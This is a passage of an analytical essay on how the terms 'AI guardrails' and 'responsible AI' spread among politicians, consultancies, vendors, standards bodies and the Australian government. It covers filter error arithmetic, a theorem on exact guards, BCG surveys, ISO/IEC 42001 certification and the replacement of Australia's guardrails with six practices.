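Politicians took up the word at almost the same time. On 18 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told reporters at the G7 summit that AI needed "guardrails in place", according to Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). At the same summit Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for guardrails that reflected democratic values, according to Inquirer Technology's *G7 Leaders Call For AI Regulations*. Six days later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI,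 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) said that the technology's success depended on "the right guardrails". These statements came within a month of NVIDIA's launch, but politicians had been talking about the guardrails of democracy for years, so they need not have picked up the word from NVIDIA.

On 21 June 2023 (CSIS, 2023), Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, outlined a plan for AI legislation. The text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* contains "guardrails" six times. The speech is a small case of interpretative viability, because the word's meaning changes within it. Early on, Schumer warned that companies might not "insert guardrails on their own" if their competitors didn't have to, so a guardrail is something a company builds. Later he asked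 for guardrails "regulating how AI is developed, audited, and deployed", by which point a guardrail is a law.

Consultants then explained the word to managers. McKinsey's *What are AI guardrails?*, from 2024, compares highway barriers to systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with its standards, policies and values. It lists five types. Appropriateness guardrails remove toxic or biased content, hallucination guardrails catch factual errors, regulatory-compliance guardrails check output against the rules, and validation guardrails check for whatever else the company specifies. The fifth type, "alignment guardrails", keeps output close to what users expect and can help to "maintain brand consistency", whereas the alignment research at Anthropic was concerned with blackmail by AI models.

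McKinsey's explainer is a decent introduction to filters. It describes a checker that flags a bad answer and a corrector that rewrites it, with the two steps repeating until the answer passes or the system reaches a limit. McKinsey also warns that guardrails can't guarantee safety. But the explainer is also a sales document, in which McKinsey says guardrails can bring competitive advantage and recommends its own product, Iguazio, for running them at scale. Its main example is a chatbot at the bank ING with filters for sensitive information and risky advice, but McKinsey gives no figures for how well the filters worked.

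Later definitions were broader still, and nearly anything that makes AI safer would qualify under them. *What are AI guardrails?*, which Krantz and Jonker (2025) wrote for IBM, included policies, technical controls and monitoring. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) made guardrails one of nine pillars of AI governance, separate from safety, monitoring and accountability, and also called human oversight "a fundamental guardrail".

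People use "guardrails" to mean filters, instructions in prompts, company policies and legal rules, which differ enough to need separate treatment.

### The filter and its arithmetic

A filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. The simplest filters search for banned phrases. Meta trained Llama Guard, a small language model, to classify requests and answers using a list of risk categories. It matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public tests, and companies can change the categories to suit their business. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* points out that this kind of filter isn't guaranteed to be reliable, because its classifications depend on how well the model understands the categories.

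The company that runs a filter can check it by collecting requests, having people label them as harmful or harmless, and counting the filter's mistakes. Outsiders can try a few requests of their own, but they don't see the real traffic, so they usually rely on the vendor's figures. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertised that customers could block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content, which is a best case. To judge a filter, a buyer also needs to know how much harmless content it blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would catch 100% of harmful content.

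An example with invented numbers shows why both kinds of mistake matter. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| Illustrative example | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

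The filter lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 blocked requests, about 9%, are harmful. If the company closed the account behind every blocked request, most of the people it punished would have done nothing wrong.

This happens because harmless requests are so much more common that the 1% blocked by mistake outnumber the harmful ones caught. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same filter would be right about 49% of the time when it blocked something. So a company can't assume that a figure from a vendor's test will hold for its own customers. Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The filter in the example is right about roughly 99.0% of requests, but allowing every request would be right 99.9% of the time, because 99.9% of requests are harmless.

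The company could make the filter stricter to catch some of the remaining fifty, but it would also turn away more harmless users. This would be more worthwhile if the fifty were requests for help with a weapon than if they were requests for rude jokes.

### Why no filter can be perfect for every rule

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves that for some rules, no amount of engineering can remove both kinds of mistake. In the paper, the filter is called a *guard* and the set of forbidden outputs a *policy*. A guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, since a guard can block everything or pass everything.

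Their main theorem is about a language model that could produce any finite text. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether the policy forbids a particular text. They can go through the possible prompts, and the possible outcomes of the model's random choices, until the model produces that text. The search will end because the model can produce any text. They can then run the guard on the prompt and the text to get the answer. This procedure is such an algorithm, so if no such algorithm exists, an exact guard can't exist either.

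A ban on listed phrases is decidable because a computer can search for them, but a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful, such as wiping a disk, is undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every computation, whether it finishes. Any computation can be put in a program that runs it and wipes the disk only if it finishes, so a guard that judged all such programs correctly would also have to determine whether every computation finishes.

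Every guard for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only a finite number, somebody could list the exceptions and add the list to the guard to make it exact. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many texts that the policy permits.

"Infinitely many" is less serious than it sounds, because it counts possible texts, most of which will never appear. Amer and colleagues write, "None of this shows that guardrails are ineffective." They show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks a permitted output. It allows the permitted texts that are likely to come up and blocks everything else. However, no general method can produce such a guard for an undecidable policy. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so their possible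 outputs are finite and an exact guard exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when somebody is trying to get past the filter. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the chance that the use comes from an attacker, the chance that the attacker succeeds, and the smallest loss a success would cause. This minimum holds whatever the filter's average error. If one use in 10,000 came from an attacker, half of those attacks succeeded, and each success did at least $1 million of damage (again, invented numbers), the expected loss would be at least $50 per use.

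Exact control is sometimes possible at a different point. When an AI agent writes and runs a program, a guard that checks the program beforehand can't always determine whether it will delete a database. But a monitor that intercepts every command as the program issues it can block each delete command and allow everything else. This works only if somebody has specified the harmful actions and the monitor can detect and stop all of them. It doesn't help when the harm comes from the content of a text.

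So a contract or law requiring that a system "never" produce some kind of harmful text, defined by its meaning or effects, may require the impossible. Amer and colleagues want such rules to specify the error rate they tolerate, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. They also want the people who write the rules to account for what is lost when a filter blocks answers, because some of those answers could be warnings that somebody needed.

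### Instructions, policies and laws

The theorem concerns programs that inspect outputs, but many guardrails don't inspect outputs. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that guardrails usually work by setting the system prompt, a text that the developer places before each conversation. It might tell the model to be respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. The same model reads this instruction and writes the answer, and there is no other safeguard if it fails to comply. The developer has to run tests to find out how often the model follows the instruction, and users usually can't see the instruction or the test results. A new version of the model may follow the same instruction less closely, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

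Some products combine instructions with filters. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* explains that NeMo Guardrails finds the stored conversation patterns most like the current conversation and gives them to the language model as examples. This step guides the model without blocking anything. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that describes the software, presents these programmable rails as a supplement to the limits built into a model during training, and tells developers to test them thoroughly before deploying them.

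Some guardrails are company policies that govern what people do, which might include requiring a manager's approval for each new AI tool. Techopedia's glossary entry *What is an AI Guardrail?* includes rules for collecting training data and for the ownership of AI-generated content in this category. A policy works through staff training, supervision and the threat of discipline. An internal auditor can compare it with records of what employees did, but outsiders can at most read it. It can fail in both ways that theorists of decoupling describe, because people may ignore it or may follow it carefully without preventing any harm.

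Legal rules bind the company itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids certain uses of AI. Anyone can read the law, and regulators and courts can demand documents that customers would never see. Laws fail when nobody enforces them, a later government repeals them or they target the wrong thing. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might even stop developers from finding this out. Governments also use "guardrails" for guidance that nobody has to follow, as in the voluntary version of Australia's ten guardrails.

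Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot. The hospital's policy forbids this, and a filter might recognise the personal data and block the request. The chatbot might have an instruction not to repeat such details, and a regulator might be able to fine the hospital afterwards under a privacy law. If the hospital had told patients it had "guardrails in place", it could have meant the policy, the filter, the instruction or the law, but only the filter could have stopped the record from reaching the model.

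### Guardrails or leashes?

Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, think regulators should drop the metaphor. A guardrail on a road is fixed, so whoever installs it must know where the road goes. Once installed, it protects drivers without further human involvement. AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for regulators to map the roads in advance. The word may also encourage people to think the job is finished once the rules exist.

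Coglianese and Crum would rather have *leashes*, by which they mean management-based regulation. Each company must identify the risks of its own systems, write a plan for reducing them, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan. Regulators or outside auditors can inspect the records. The company has some freedom to explore, like a dog on a leash, but remains under supervision. Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness declined after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Neither result shows that the method would work for AI, where harms are often harder to count than cases of food poisoning.

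Coglianese and Crum's objection concerns legal rules, and it is convincing for many of them. A regulator can't write one detailed standard that suits both a cancer scanner and a chatbot. The objection is weaker where lawmakers know exactly what they want to stop. The AI Act both bans practices such as social scoring by governments (Article 5) and requires "a continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems (Article 9). Coglianese and Crum accept that the two approaches can coexist, and suggest that a regulation might reasonably require a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to somebody who asks about self-harm.

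For filters, the objection is half right. People do need to keep testing a filter and reviewing what it blocks after installing it. But the filter has to judge a million requests without a person deciding each one, which is the feature of guardrails that Coglianese and Crum dislike. Ongoing management can improve a filter without replacing it, and Coglianese and Crum expect companies on a leash to install their own guardrails.

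A company policy can be either a guardrail or a leash in their sense. A one-line handbook ban on all chatbots is as rigid as a roadside barrier and will probably be out of date within a year. A policy with a named owner, regular tests and a revision date is already a leash, whatever the company calls it.

The objection about rigidity fails for prompt instructions. If anything, they are too loose, because the model may not follow them.

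Leashes have their own weakness, which follows from the research on decoupling. An inspector can find out fairly easily whether a company is doing something the law bans, but it is much harder to find out whether a risk-management plan is more than paperwork. A company could write a new plan every year without changing its product. Coglianese and Crum say that good results are never guaranteed and that plans need audits and continual updating. One of their examples shows how a leash can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The car's human overseer was supposed to take control if the system failed, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. This is plausible, but the reviewer would have been a second human check added because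 the first had failed.

People who build AI systems have argued about the word too, and for nearly the opposite reason. In 2026 staff at the digital agency dxw debated it on Slack and published both sides in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*. The critics said that a physical barrier is fairly predictable and that people can usually see where it has failed. An AI guardrail may be only a polite instruction, or a second AI checking the first, and nobody knows clearly how likely it is to fail. Clients who hear "guardrail" may believe that a bad outcome, such as an AI deleting a live database, can't happen. The critics wanted to talk to clients about threats, costs and acceptable risks, as they would for any other software.

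The defenders replied that real guardrails aren't perfect either. People can climb over balcony guardrails, and motorway barriers corrode. They added that the word is in the dictionary and in common use, so trying to replace it might be wasted effort. Both sides agreed that they should be open with clients about the risks and not hide behind any metaphor.

This evidence is useful because it comes from people who have to explain these systems to the organisations that pay for them. But it is one conversation at one agency, and dxw gives no example of a client who was misled. The defenders may be too pessimistic about changing the vocabulary, since AWS replaced "guardrail" with "control" in its cloud rules. However, AWS then used the old word for a new product, which somewhat supports their pessimism.

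dxw's critics say that AI guardrails are often non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results, while McKinsey says that most are "fully deterministic". Both could be right about different guardrails, since a list of banned phrases gives the same result every time but a chatbot following an instruction may not. McKinsey offers no count to support "most", and a deterministic filter can still be wrong, in which case it repeats the mistake whenever it receives the same request. A client would learn more about a chatbot's safety from the two error rates in a table like the one above than from either description.

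## How did consultants and vendors spread "responsible AI"?

"Responsible AI" reached companies as a set of promises, a few years before AI "guardrails" did. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 documents that set out principles for ethical AI, most of them from 2016 or later. By then, more than 20 companies had written such documents, according to *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020). Google promised to "be socially beneficial", and the software company Tieto was "committed to harness AI for good, for the planet and humankind". An outsider would probably struggle to show that either company had broken its promise. SAP, another software company, was more specific and proposed a steering committee and an advisory panel on AI ethics.

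"Responsible AI" was one of several names for the same subject from the start. Schiff and colleagues chose it but noted that other people used "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI".

Companies then created jobs in responsible AI. Ruster quotes a 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues that found the same order in older fields such as privacy and diversity, where organisations published principles, appointed people to dedicated roles, and then began to worry that the work had only a "cosmetic impact". The consultancy Accenture had a responsible AI group by 2020, when Rakova worked there. By 2022 the clothing retailer H&M had a head of responsible AI and data, and IBM had a global leader for AI ethics.

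Software companies also gave away tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which looks for bias in datasets. A 2019 review by Morley and colleagues found 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. Schiff and colleagues thought there were already too many, because nobody had tested them enough to show which worked best, and many lacked practical instructions. Managers choosing among them therefore had a good reason to pay for advice.

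The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a second wave of responsible AI programmes. In a 2025 survey by Boston Consulting Group, nearly a third of programmes were less than a year old and another 40% were between one and three years old. By then a manager could buy almost every part of a programme.

### What companies can buy

The table lists the main products. Its last column uses DiMaggio and Powell's terms for pressure by force (coercive), by example (mimetic) and by professional norms (normative). These labels are inferred from how each product works.

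| Product | Who usually pays | Who measures | What the buyer gets | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive survey | A sponsoring consultancy | Managers, describing their own companies | Publicity for the sponsor, comparison figures for readers | Mimetic |
| Expert panel | A sponsoring consultancy | Nobody; panellists give opinions | Publicity for the sponsor, arguments for readers to take to a board | Normative |
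| Maturity model | The client | The client's staff answer, the consultancy scores | A stage, a score and a list of gaps | Mimetic |
| Self-assessment tool | A sponsor, sometimes a government | The user | A comparison with similar companies, and advice | Mimetic |
| Governance software and audits | The client | The software or the auditor | Monitoring and reports | Coercive where a law requires audits, otherwise mimetic |
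| Training | The employer or student | The course provider | Skills and a credential | Normative |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company that wants the certificate | An accredited certification body | A certificate, usually for three years | Coercive where customers require it, otherwise mimetic |

### The MIT and BCG programme

In 2022 *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a magazine for managers published by MIT's business school, began a joint programme on responsible AI with the consultancy BCG. The programme included a survey of executives and a panel of experts. The panel was in its fifth year in 2026, when it discussed AI's effects on workers, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*. Abrahamson listed consultancies, business media and business schools as separate kinds of fashion setter, and this programme involves all three.

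MIT Sloan Management Review used this format for other subjects before responsible AI. *Big Ideas Initiatives* lists its earlier programmes on social business and the internet of things, and eight years of work with BCG on sustainability. The Review invites firms to become a "Collaborating Partner", which it says will help "build your perception as a trusted source", and directs interested firms to its sales team.

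Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022) wrote the first report on responsible AI, *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. Sayed's reprint describes the research as "in collaboration with and sponsored by" BCG. Elizabeth Renieris was a researcher at Oxford, and David Kiron was an editor at the magazine. Steven Mills was BCG's chief AI ethics officer, whose job included guiding clients as they set up responsible AI programmes.

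BCG's press release, *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022), defines responsible AI as a framework for making AI systems work "in the service of good for individuals and society" while achieving "transformative business impact". BCG has since published a different definition on its sales page, *What is Responsible AI?*, where the systems "align with organizational purpose and ethical values". The newer definition still includes transformative business impact but no longer mentions individuals and society.

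BCG's press release on the survey of 1,093 executives opened by contrasting the 84% who thought responsible AI should be on top management's agenda with the 25% who had a comprehensive programme. Those figures measure different things, since a subject can be on the agenda without there being a comprehensive programme for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI* gives a fairer comparison from the same research, in which 82% thought the subject should be on the agenda and 55% said it already was. The magazine called this 27-point gap "dramatic", but it is less than half the 59-point gap in the press release.

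When the magazine asked its expert panel whether responsible AI belonged on top management's agenda, 18 of 21 panellists said it did. Several of them worked on responsible AI for a living, so their agreement was to be expected. The magazine also printed the doubts. Tae Wan Kim, who teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted "more evidence" that top management's attention did any good, and cited Google's firing of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru as a reason for caution.

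BCG (2023) reported from a second survey that 55% of AI failures came from third-party tools, meaning tools made outside the company, and Mills urged companies to "double down and invest in a robust RAI program". Because 53% of the organisations surveyed used no other kind of AI, third-party tools would have caused a large share of the failures even if they were no worse than the rest. BCG put the 55% at the top of its sales page, where a reader might conclude that third-party tools are especially dangerous. Below the figures, BCG offers a "battle-tested" framework, consultants to write policies and design a responsible AI council, and software for testing.

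BCG had promoted the idea of a shortfall before the joint programme began. In 2021, *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?*, by Mills, Duranton and colleagues, presented a maturity model, a scale for ranking how far an organisation has developed a practice. BCG surveyed executives at 1,034 large organisations. Each executive chose one of four descriptions of the organisation's progress, from "no progress" to "fully implemented", and then answered 21 questions on seven subjects, such as fairness and privacy. BCG used the answers to sort the organisations into four stages, from "lagging" to "leading", and concluded that about 55% were less advanced than their executives believed.

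BCG compared each executive's summary with its own scoring of that executive's more detailed answers, and nobody inspected the organisations. The 55% therefore shows how often the summary was more favourable than BCG's score. The executives may well have been too optimistic, but the size of the shortfall depends on how strictly BCG scored their answers. Mills and colleagues were especially concerned about organisations that wrongly thought they had finished, because these were "not likely to make further investments". Monitaur, a vendor of AI governance software, summarised the article for its own readers (2021) and answered the question in the title with "Yes, you probably are".

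BCG also joined the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses and certifies AI systems, and planned to use the institute's assessments with its clients. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Executives Are Coming to See RAI as More Than Just a Technology Issue* shows that the institute's executive director, Ashley Casovan, also sat on the joint panel.

So BCG helps define responsible AI, pays for research on how many companies have it, announces that most fall short, and sells help. All of this comes from pages that the partners published themselves.

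### In defence of the consultants

The shortfall BCG describes may be real even if BCG profits from it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) found a similar pattern without asking executives. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in the annual reports of UK listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% had disclosures about it that counted as substantive, which meant describing a specific mechanism and giving concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Companies can do more than they report, however.

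In its article on the 2025 survey, BCG wrote that many companies "are chasing the label, not the substance", because they expand policies and basic training while neglecting tests. This comes close to accusing them of symbolic adoption, which suggests that BCG wants to do more than sell labels.

The article recommends BCG's own tools, but a company could follow much of the advice without hiring anyone. The article advises companies to list every AI system they use, with its purpose, its data and the people it affects, and to let low-risk uses through quickly so that checks are concentrated on the dangerous ones. Under such a policy, the employees who skipped a full assessment of the spelling checker to spend their time on the hiring tool would have been following the rules. BCG has also released ARTKIT, its red-teaming software, as open source, so outsiders can inspect and use it.

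There is less evidence that clients' AI systems improve. In two of BCG's success stories, a life insurer received a register of risks and controls, and a financial company received a framework for testing bias. BCG doesn't report either company's error rates before and after the work, or describe any client for whom the work failed. Zbaracki found that stories about total quality management became rosier as managers retold them, and a consultancy's list of successes is likely to make accounts of responsible AI rosier too.

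### Assessments, software and training

Governments pay for some assessments. The firm Fifth Quadrant developed the tool on *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, and Australia's National AI Centre sponsored it. A business answers questions and gets a rating, a comparison with businesses of similar size in its industry, and advice on what to improve. The centre has less to gain from a bad score than a consultancy would. But the comparison can mislead, because a retailer that tests nothing will look normal if most small retailers never test their AI tools.

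Large accounting firms sell broader packages. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit, EY's "Trusted AI" and a service that KPMG promises will expose risks without "compromising on innovation". KPMG also has a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft that includes AI products for clients, so it earns money when clients use more AI as well as when they worry about it.

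Monitoring software and audits can measure a working model, which an executive survey can't. *AI auditing* (2024) lists startups such as Arthur AI and Fiddler AI, whose software monitors models, including for fairness and privacy. It also lists small audit firms such as ORCAA and BABL AI, which help companies comply with a New York City law requiring yearly audits of AI hiring tools. The weakness is that the client pays, and *AI auditing* describes such audits as "subordinate to client needs".

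A vendor can also build its own idea of responsibility into the product. In TDAN's *When the Vendor Defines "Responsible AI"*, Christine Haskell, a consultant and lecturer in information management, separates a product's features, such as a content filter or a reminder to take a break, from its governance, which is about who sets the rules and who can enforce them. If only the vendor can do either, Haskell argues, the customer is "outsourcing governance to the manufacturer", and the vendor can change its mind later. Haskell gives no example of this, but it could happen with any software that the vendor updates remotely.

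Training gives people in different companies the same ideas about what a responsible AI programme should contain. Northeastern University's *RAI Practice* (2025) advertises an executive masterclass, a free certificate course and its own maturity assessment. The training company Skillsoft includes the 2022 report by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG in its catalogue, so staff at other companies can study research that a consultancy sponsored.

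### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

In December 2023 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for an AI management system. A management system is the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, 2026).

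To get the certificate, a company must do more than write a policy. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), requires top management to assign responsibilities and provide the necessary resources. The company must also assess risks in a way that gives consistent results, consider the consequences for individuals and societies, audit itself, and keep records that an outside auditor can examine.

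But the company itself makes the most important choices, such as which of its activities the system covers and which risks are acceptable. It compares its controls with a list in the standard, and can leave out listed controls if it documents why. Its own management accepts whatever risk remains. ISO notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate shows a company has a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. For example, two companies that use AI to screen job applicants could both hold the certificate even if one tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified people and the other rejects 20%, provided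 each company assessed the risk by its own criteria, recorded its decision and followed its procedures.

The certificate is fairly good evidence against what Bromley and Powell call policy-practice decoupling, because an outsider has looked for signs that people follow the policy. It is weak evidence against what they call means-ends decoupling, because the auditor doesn't have to check whether the policy makes the hiring tool fairer.

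Buyers also need to know what the certificate covers. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, and did not mention its other services in the announcement. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AWS got its certificate eight months before ISO (2025) published the special requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems.

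Certification bodies also sell help preparing for certification. DNV (*ISO/IEC 42001*) offers training, self-assessments and gap analysis, and BSI (2025) offers training and a pre-certification assessment. DNV tells companies that a certificate can help them win business from customers who require one. The standard is voluntary, but suppliers to those customers effectively have to meet it.

Consultancies can market their own certification as experience. KPMG Canada (2026) announced that an outside firm, Schellman, had certified it, and said this gave it "first-hand experience" for supporting clients. The announcement also cites KPMG's own survey, in which 82% of Canadian business leaders said worries about data security, privacy and risk were slowing or pausing parts of their AI strategy. KPMG may well give better advice after going through certification. It is unclear how many companies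 have followed, since certification by accredited bodies began only in 2024 and 2025 and *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption "thin".

### A fashion, an institution or a new label?

By most counts, use of the vocabulary is still rising. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched job adverts in 22 countries. The share of AI-related adverts that mentioned responsible AI rose from almost zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, and growth sped up from 2024. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before. The number had grown steadily since 2019.

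Company reports changed more suddenly. Jaworski and Sutton found mentions of AI risk in 2.8% of UK annual reports in 2020, 9.8% in 2023 and 30.4% in 2024. A company can mention AI risk without using the phrase "responsible AI", though. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) found commitments to responsible AI, such as principles or policy statements, at 88% of the technology companies in its sample and 40% of the others. Those figures cover a single point in time, so they can't show a trend.

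None of these curves yet shows the rise and fall of a finished fashion. Articles on quality circles rose, peaked and fell back within about six years, whereas responsible AI has been growing more common in job adverts and research for at least that long. But fashions and lasting institutions both grow at first, so it is too early to tell which responsible AI is. ChatGPT may also have restarted a fashion that would otherwise have faded, which the counts can't rule out.

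They are also bad at detecting a change of label. Hiring Lab counted "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety" together, so its curve would not have moved if employers had switched from "responsible" to "governance". Researchers mix the terms too. *Responsible AI* (2024), a study of publications, defined its subject by analysing work on explainable, trustworthy and ethical AI.

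*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) counted each word separately on OpenAI's website. "Governance" rose from no mentions to 33 in one year, then fell to 18 and then 5. "Trustworthy" went from 3 to 32, then 51, then 24. "Responsible" stayed at about 50 a year after 2023, and "safety" peaked at nearly 700, while only 16 articles used "ethics" or a related word. So at OpenAI neither "governance" nor "trustworthy" replaced "responsible". One AI developer's website is a poor guide to banks and retailers, but the labels seem to be accumulating elsewhere too, at least for now. KPMG Canada's announcement includes a commitment to "responsible AI", a discussion of "AI governance" and a quotation from its national leader of "Trusted AI".

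Regulators do not seem to have caused most of the growth. Hiring Lab found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI regulation and the share of its AI job adverts that mention responsible AI. In BCG's 2025 survey, 87% of respondents said that people or bodies inside the organisation were mainly responsible for holding it to account for its use of AI, and only 7.5% named outside regulators. These findings suggest that imitation and professional norms spread responsible AI more than legal coercion did. The evidence is imperfect. A board may demand a programme because it fears a future law, and multinational companies often post the same advert in several countries.

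Certification could make the vocabulary last. Most large American companies that adopted quality circles had dropped them by 1987, yet Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) shows 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, is not yet among the 16 standards in that survey. If large customers begin to require certification to it, their suppliers will have a reason to keep their AI policies and yearly audits after consultants move on to another phrase.

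## How have governments taken up and dropped the words?

Between September 2024 and December 2025, the Australian government published ten voluntary AI "guardrails", proposed a law to make ten guardrails compulsory, replaced the voluntary ten with six "essential practices", and dropped the proposed law. In November 2026 it announced compulsory rules for a narrower group of companies. It also published a crosswalk, a table that matches each old requirement with its replacement, so anyone can check which practices were kept when the wording changed.

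### Two lists of ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* on 5 September 2024. The standard's ten guardrails were all tasks for managers, such as naming a person responsible for AI, testing systems before use and keeping records. Managers were meant to carry them out continuously, which makes them closer to what Coglianese and Crum call leashes than to roadside barriers.

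The same month, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed compulsory guardrails for developers and users of AI in "high-risk settings", and for general-purpose models. Its paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), said the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". It cited a government paper from January 2024, which had found broad consensus that voluntary guardrails were not enough to prevent harm. The government could add the guardrails to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law, or pass an AI Act covering the whole economy.

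The first nine guardrails had the same headings in both lists. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to engage with stakeholders, the people an AI system might affect, and consider their needs. The tenth mandatory guardrail was to undertake *conformity assessments*, formal checks that would "demonstrate and certify compliance" with the other nine. The voluntary standard had no such check, although the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described some of its record-keeping and testing steps as preparation for one.

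*Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, an essay by a security practitioner, calls conformity assessment the only real addition in the mandatory proposal. That is true of the headings, but it understates the difference. A company can ignore a voluntary guardrail without breaking any law, so making the other nine guardrails compulsory would have been a large change. The text under the headings also differed. Guardrail 1 in both lists was to "establish, implement and publish" an accountability process. The mandatory version said companies would have to make the process available to the public. *The 10 guardrails*, in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the voluntary version, had 21 detailed items under guardrail 1, and none of them called for a company to publish anything.

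The voluntary standard was partly preparation for the law. According to the standard, companies might need their records for future conformity assessments, and adopting the guardrails would make later rules easier to comply with. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure, even though the law did not exist yet. A bank that expected an inspection in 2026 had a good reason to start keeping test results in 2024.

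### What survived the move to six practices

On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the standard with guidance in two versions. The full version, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), is for governance professionals and technical experts. The short version, Foundations, is for organisations just starting to use AI. Both have the same six headings: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control.

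The old standard had 116 numbered items. The full version has 74 and Foundations has 30, of which only 13 come under "getting started". These counts exaggerate the cuts because some new items combine several old ones. The centre says that it removed redundant language and that all the old practices are now part of the full version. The crosswalk supports this for many items but not all.

| Requirement | Voluntary standard, 2024 | Full version, 2025 | Foundations, 2025 |
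|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | Detailed inventory | Kept, almost unchanged | Kept, as a first step |
| Engagement with affected people | Separate guardrail | Kept, as part of practice 2 | Kept, shorter |
| Permission to deploy | From the accountable person | Kept, with written reasons | Absent |
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable, with thresholds and reasons | "Clear" criteria | Absent |
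| Test report | Results for every test case, causes of failures, remedies | Documented tests and outcomes | General advice to document everything |
| Red teaming | For general-purpose systems | For developers of general-purpose AI | "Stress-test", as a later step |
| Audits | By an independent team, where risk warrants | Where risk warrants | Absent, but "consider" outside testing |
| Monitoring logs | Auditable | Absent | Absent |
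| Reports of serious incidents | No general requirement | To regulators or the public | Internal investigation only |

The biggest loss is in the acceptance criteria, which are the results a system must achieve before anyone uses it. Under the old standard, each criterion had to be measurable and linked to a particular harm. The organisation had to state the threshold at which it would consider the harm under control, justify its choice and record it in a registry. An employer worried that its hiring tool might reject women unfairly would have had to write down how large a gap in rejection rates it would accept, and why. The full version of the new guidance requires "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the intended use and the risks. The employer could satisfy this with a threshold, but perhaps also with a sentence saying that the tool should treat applicants fairly. The requirement used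 to be fairly exact and now has the openness to different readings that Benders and Van Veen call interpretative viability.

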